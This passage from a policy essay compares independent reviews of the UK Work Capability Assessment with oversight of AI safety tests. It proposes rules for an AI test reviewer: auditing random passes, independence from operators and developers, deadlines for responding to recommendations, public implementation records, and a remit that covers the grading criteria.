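| Who is likely to challenge a result | A claimant whom the department refuses | A developer that dislikes its score |
| Which mistakes appeals tend to miss | Wrongful awards, and refusals that people are too ill or tired to contest | Results that wrongly favour the developer |
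| Who bears the cost of those mistakes | Taxpayers and claimants | Users and the public |

Claimants appealed in large numbers, and the tribunals' rulings gave the WCA's reviewers at least a rough signal that many refusals were wrong. If a dangerous AI model passes a safety test by mistake, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people at risk may never learn that there was a test. Successful appeals would therefore show a regulator only where its test had been too strict. To find where it was too lenient, the regulator needs to check a random sample of passes, as in an audit of answer keys.

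The appointment rules need to change for the same reason. Keeping the WCA's reviewers independent would have meant moving their appointment and staff out of DWP. An AI reviewer's appointment and staff need to be independent of both the test's operator and the developers. AI developers don't need the help with evidence and representation that claimants do, so the money for that help should go to users and outside experts, who would otherwise find it hard to take part.

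### Three rules for an AI review

The first rule is a duty to respond by a fixed date. Section 10 required ministers to publish a report but not to answer it. They did answer, but they had no legal deadline and were sometimes vague. The law that sets up an AI review could give the body responsible for the test 90 days to accept or reject each recommendation, with reasons, a completion date and the name of the person in charge. The reviewer should let the operator and developers check the report only for factual errors and security risks, then publish it before the body responds. If the body misses the deadline, every score affected by the disputed criteria should carry a public warning until it responds.

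Ministers or regulators should still be free to reject advice about values, such as where to set a pass mark, because they answer to the public for the consequences. They should have much less freedom to reject findings of fact. If a reviewer proves that an answer key is wrong, the operator should have to correct or remove the item, but could appeal to independent experts.

The implementation record also has to be public, and somebody other than the operator should keep it. Each recommendation needs a permanent number and separate entries for the response, the date the change began, whether it is still in force and what effect it had. The entry for DWP's extra calls to claimants would have changed from "accepted" to "in use" and then to "mostly withdrawn". In AI, readers of such a record could see that an operator had added a penalty for dangerous advice to one version of a rubric and dropped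 it from the next without announcing it. The reviewer should check the entries again at least a year after each change.

Finally, the remit has to cover the criteria themselves, including the weights, the pass mark and the method of grading. A reviewer who can improve only the procedure may improve how people are treated without fixing a bad test. The operator's changes should meet the same standard of evidence as everyone else's, and any trial of rival criteria needs its own budget, a deadline and a manager from outside the operator. If the operator misses the deadline for supplying data, the reviewer should be able to report on the criteria using whatever evidence is available. The duty to review should last as long as the test has legal consequences, since the Work Capability Assessment was still being used to decide people's incomes long after its last reviewer had left.
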